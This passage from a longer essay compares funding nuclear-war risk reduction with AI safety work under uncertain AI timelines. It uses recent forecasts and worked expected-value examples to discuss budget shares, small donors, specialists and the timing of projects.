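The group's dates moved much closer in November, after METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigators spent 11 weeks on the work and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

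Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' own work. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so their own work has to go about four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas run out sooner at that pace, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to around ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. If faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

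In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR within a week. They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

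METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible would expect later dates. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

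Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20%, and by 2050 from 50% to about 40%.

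Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. Experts gave a 35% chance on average that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's, and superforecasters gave about 32%.

Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which adds that nobody agrees on what AGI means. Toby Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept that median but said he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

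| Forecast | Event | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
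| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Recent experience is a reason to shift the later forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and those effects are closer to what makes AI transformative than test scores are.

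Ord concludes that so much expert disagreement calls for a broad distribution of dates. That still seems right after the METR report, though the early dates now deserve more weight than when he wrote.

### Averaging the chance of war

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in three years, a 30% chance in ten and a 20% chance in 40, and that the annual nuclear hazard *h* is 0.5%. We can find the overall chance of a nuclear war before transformative AI arrives by multiplying the chance of war before each date by that date's probability and adding the results.

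| Arrival | Probability | Chance of war first | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 1.5% | 0.7 points |
| 10 years | 30% | 4.9% | 1.5 points |
| 40 years | 20% | 18.2% | 3.6 points |
| All dates | 100% | | 5.8 points |

The average chance of war is about 5.8%, and 62% of that risk comes from the 40-year case, which has a one in five chance. Someone who planned on the most likely date would use 1.5% and understate the risk by a factor of about four.

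Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how little a single date can convey. As Ord describes it, the most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The forecast put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on anything later. Under this forecast, a plan that assumed arrival in the most likely term had about a two in three chance of being wrong.

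The average date works better than the most likely one for some purposes, such as estimating the chance of war. In the three-date example, the average is 12.5 years, which gives a 6.1% chance of war, close to the correct 5.8%. But using the average underestimates the years of peace lost to war, because that number grows with the square of the timeline. Ending nuclear risk would add about 0.8 years of peace on average across the three dates, but a single 12.5-year timeline gives only 0.35.

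Very late dates can dominate the average even more. A common shortcut represents a broad forecast by three points, with 30% of the weight on the 10th percentile, 40% on the median and 30% on the 90th percentile. For Ord's forecast, these points are roughly three, 12 and 100 years. The average chance of war is then about 15%, compared with 5.8% at his median date, and four-fifths of it comes from the 100-year case. But hardly any nuclear project started today would still be reducing risk late in the century. If a project's effects last 20 years, the average chance of a war that it might prevent falls to about 5.6%.

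### Averaging the returns

The next step is to average the return on each kind of work across timelines, then divide one average by the other. In the worked example, where the loss given war *L* and the AI catastrophe risk *p* are both 10%, the break-even multiplier is 74 if transformative AI arrives in three years, 23 if it arrives in ten years and 6 if it arrives in 40 years. Dividing the average returns gives the correct overall multiplier, 19. Averaging the three multipliers directly, weighted by probability, would incorrectly give 45.

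The error arises because a ratio leaves out how much is at stake on each date. When nuclear work can contribute almost nothing on a given date, the multiplier for that date is enormous and raises the average, even though a funder would lose very little by being wrong about nuclear work on that date.

The error becomes more serious when *p* and *g* change with the arrival date, as they should, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare and the field will be larger by the time of a later one. Suppose *p* is 20% in the three-year case, 10% in the ten-year case and 5% in the 40-year case, and that total effort on AI safety grows by 10% a year. Under the logarithmic rule, if transformative AI arrives in three years, a unit of work done now would remove 75% as large a share of AI risk as it would if transformative AI arrived today. The figure falls to 39% for arrival in ten years and 2%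 for arrival in 40.

| | 3 years | 10 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe risk | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| What today's AI safety work still adds | 75% | 39% | 2% |
| Break-even multiplier | 126 | 9 | 0.06 |

These multipliers compare *f* with the value *g* would have if transformative AI arrived today. Averaging them gives 65. Averaging the inverted ratios, with nuclear work in the numerator, gives a multiplier of 0.3, which would make nuclear work look better for almost anyone. Averaging the returns before taking their ratio gives 16.

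With these inputs, 86% of the value of AI safety work comes from the three-year case, while 64% of the value of nuclear work comes from the 40-year case. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive can sensibly plan for different futures if one works on AI safety and the other on arms control. The extra risk of war around AI's arrival narrows the gap. With *p* back at 10% on every date, an extra risk of 3% raises the average chance of war to 8.7% and lowers the 40-year case's share of that chance to just under half.

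The fraction *f* also depends on the date. A nuclear project that needs four years to take effect does nothing in the three-year case. This delay lowers the average chance of a war that the project could prevent from 5.8% to 4.1%, which reduces the project's value by about 30%. Almost 80% of the remaining value comes from the 40-year case.

### The dispute over which timelines to act on

Many people who work on AI think they should act as if transformative AI were coming soon. If it does come soon, few people will have had time to help, so each person's work counts for more, and the danger is also greater. In the example above, the three-year case has a 50% probability but accounts for 10 of the 14 percentage points of total AI catastrophe risk. A plan for short timelines is also easier to change later, since people who prepared for 2028 can make a new plan in 2029, but people who prepared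 for 2040 can't recover the lost years if AI arrives in 2028.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that longer timelines have advantages too. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the effective altruism community kept growing at the 10–25% a year the note cites, resources would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. People would also understand the problem better, and they might be able to pay for controllable AI systems to do much of the safety work.

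Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more when the future that follows is likely to go well. Forethought's two sets of estimates put the value of that future 30–50% higher if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027. The 2027 case scores lower because very fast progress could let a handful of people seize power. The 2045 case also scores lower than 2035, because authoritarian governments have more time to catch up. Forethought calls many of these inputs guesses and says that a slightly different model could have reversed the order. Applying the first set of values to the three-date example, with the ten-year case worth most and the 40-year case least, raises the multiplier only from 19 to about 22.

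Someone who could lower the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this standard. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to train people or build organisations. Forethought therefore suggests that direct workers focus on short timelines, funders on 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways on 2045.

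Another argument for focusing on longer timelines depends on how likely disaster is if AI arrives soon. If AI arriving next year would almost certainly end in disaster whatever anyone did, work aimed at that case would be wasted, and effort would do more in the later cases where people have a chance. If the early case is dangerous but people can still influence it, the same reasoning favours working on it. The comparison depends on how much the work lowers the risk, and that reduction may be small when the risk is close to 100%.

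Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, but thinks the people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in preparing for one. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When the best available project takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact as an error, since an author might bitterly regret a book that came out too late and still have been right to write it.

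After METR's report, many people would put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years well above 20%. If the chance is 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its expected value, so it has to be two and a half times as good as a quick project to be worth starting. Some projects are that good, such as Giving What We Can, a charitable pledge organisation that Ord helped launch in 2009 and that more than 10,000 people have since joined.

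The dispute is simpler for nuclear work, which gains value as the wait for transformative AI lengthens. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe other than AI takeover or a seizure of power, mainly from war or bioweapons, at 1.5–3% over the next century if AI research is automated by 2027, and 4.5–5% if it is automated by 2045. Each extra year of waiting therefore adds roughly 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points. The worked example uses only 0.05 points a year for nuclear war, and the middle estimates (*h* = 0.25%, *L* = 1%) imply 0.0025. Forethought's figures also cover pandemics, so they don't show that the middle estimates are too low, but they suggest that its researchers would not consider the danger of waiting negligible.

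### Dividing a whole field's budget

Diminishing returns are a reason to fund both kinds of work even when one looks much better. Under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar spent on a problem achieves an amount proportional to the *stakes* (what it would be worth to remove the whole risk) divided by the total effort so far. A funder who controlled all the money would keep moving it to whichever problem offered more per dollar until the two were equal. If a doubling of effort removes the same share of either risk, that point comes when:

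nuclear effort / AI safety effort = nuclear stakes / AI stakes

The ratio of the stakes is the inverse of the break-even multiplier, so nuclear work's share of the budget is 1/(1 + multiplier).

| Arrival | Nuclear share, worked example | Nuclear share, middle estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.1% |
| 15 years | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 17% | 1% |
| Three-date example | 5% | 0.3% |

The middle estimates agree fairly well with Carl Shulman's ratio of under 1%.

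If doubling effort removes *k* times as large a fraction of nuclear risk as of AI risk, the nuclear share of effort becomes *k*/(*k* + multiplier). In the three-date worked example, *k* = 5 would raise that share from 5% to about 21%, and *k* = 1/5 would lower it to 1%. Nobody has measured *k*, so the table is only a starting point for arguments about budgets.

The shares apply to the total effort in both fields, including what other people already spend. Suppose donors give $30 million a year to nuclear work. If comparable AI safety work receives $200 million, nuclear work has 13% of the total, well above the 5% recommended in the three-date worked example, so new money should go to AI safety. If AI safety receives $2 billion, nuclear work has only 1.5%, and new money should go there until it reaches about $100 million. With the middle estimates, however, the nuclear share would be only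 $5.5 million even if AI safety received $2 billion, so nuclear work would already have too much. Counting $1 billion a year of similar government work would also put nuclear work far above its share in every case.

### Small donors and specialists

A person with $5,000 to give should put all of it wherever the next dollar does the most good, rather than copy the ideal split for the world's spending, because the gift is too small to change the returns in either field. If a dollar does three times as much good in one field as in the other, dividing the gift equally loses a third of the good it could do. A small donor might therefore give everything to nuclear work while believing that AI safety should get 95% of the world's budget for the two problems, provided that nuclear work now gets well under 5%.

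In practice, a small donor chooses between particular projects. An excellent nuclear project that has just lost its funding may beat an average AI safety organisation even when the general comparison favours AI safety, but the donor needs a reason to think the project is that good. With a multiplier of 19, a nuclear grant that removes 0.1% of nuclear risk per million dollars does as much good as AI safety work that removes about 0.005% of AI risk for the same money. With the middle estimates, the AI safety work would need to remove less than 0.0003%.

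The donor also has to decide when to give. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) is by a biologist with no particular skills in AI who has pledged to donate. They reasoned that they should give to global health soon, because if superintelligence goes badly they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well nobody will need their help much. Someone replied that capital might become more important after AI replaces most jobs, which would favour saving. Others thought money would probably stop being useful, and one suggested looking for projects between proven health charities and speculative AI research, such as easing international tension, which would also lower the risk of an ordinary war.

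That suggestion fits some nuclear work well, and the argument for giving soon is stronger there than for most causes. A donor who saves for three years before funding a hotline misses the whole period before transformative AI on a three-year timeline, and nearly a third of it on a ten-year timeline.

Specialists can't move their skills between causes as easily as donors can move money. Suppose a year's work by a typical newcomer would remove five times as large a share of nuclear risk as of AI risk. At a multiplier of 19, that person would do almost four times as much good in AI safety. An arms-control expert who achieves ten times as much as the newcomer in nuclear work, but no more in AI safety, would remove 50 times as large a share of nuclear risk as of AI risk. At the same multiplier, the expert would do more good by staying in nuclear work. At the middle estimates' multiplier of about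 370, the expert would do over seven times as much good in AI safety, if they lost nothing by switching.

But two years of retraining take up two-thirds of a three-year timeline, a fifth of a ten-year one and a twentieth of a 40-year one. If AI safety work is equally valuable on all three timelines, retraining reduces its expected value by about 40%. If most of the value is in the three-year case, as in the example with changing *p* and *g*, the loss is about 60%. The expert may do better to donate to AI safety, or to move to a job that uses their existing skills immediately, such as designing inspections for an agreement on AI.

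### Making the comparison

Someone with a particular choice to make can go through it as follows:

1. Choose the event that ends the comparison, then write down several possible arrival dates with probabilities that add up to 100%. Include a late date, and convert any forecast that assumes AGI before 2100 or no slowdown.
2. For each date, estimate *h*, *L* and *p*.
3. For each date, estimate *f* and *g* for the actual projects or jobs under consideration, counting only what they achieve between taking effect and the arrival of transformative AI.
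4. Work out both returns on each date, multiply them by the date's probability and add them up. Only then compare the two totals for the same amount of money or labour.
5. Repeat the calculation with lower and higher values of *L*, *f* and *g*, and see whether the answer changes.

Counting benefits after the cut-off is a common mistake. Suppose a nuclear project would eliminate the hazard for 20 years. With *h* at 0.5%, it would remove a 9.5% chance of war over that period. In the three-date example, only 4.1 percentage points of that risk come before transformative AI, so counting all 20 years more than doubles the project's value. The probability that the work stays useful afterwards needs to be estimated separately.

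Lead time is just as easy to forget, particularly for treaties and new institutions. Project plans usually include how long the money will last, but the risk may begin to fall at quite a different time.

People also compare an average dollar in one field with a marginal dollar in another. In the survey version of the resilient foods study, the average dollar was about three times as valuable as the last one. Comparing that average with the next dollar for AI safety would make the food programme look about three times as valuable as it is to a funder deciding whether to complete it. Past successes such as the first hotline create the same problem, because a donor can't fund them again.

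New evidence should change the decision when it moves the multiplier past a project's ratio *f*/*g*. Suppose a funder reads METR's report and raises the chance of arrival in three years from 50% to 70%, lowering the other two chances to 20% and 10%. In the worked example, the multiplier rises from 19 to 29. That changes the decision for a nuclear project with a ratio of 25, but not for one with a ratio of 5 or 100. An enforceable slowdown might instead change the probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%, which would lower the multiplier to about 10.

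The most useful evidence on whether the METR result deserves this much weight would be independent measurements at other AI companies and another year of data from Anthropic. The very short forecasts become more credible if progress keeps accelerating, but the later dates deserve more weight again if researchers run into a bottleneck and the pace returns to its old rate.

Evidence about a nuclear war's lasting harm could matter more than any of this, because lowering *L* from 10% to 1% raises the multiplier from 19 to 190. A convincing study of how political institutions recover after a catastrophe might therefore do more to settle the choice than a new AI forecast. A trial showing that a nuclear project works much better or worse than expected would change *f*, and a reliable safety technique for advanced AI would change *g*.

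A crisis between nuclear powers would also be a reason to recalculate. If the crisis raised the hazard to 5% for the coming year, the average chance of war before transformative AI would rise from 5.8% to about 10%, and the multiplier would fall from 19 to 11. The extra danger would all come in that first year, so it would strengthen the case for emergency diplomacy but not for a treaty that takes four years to negotiate.
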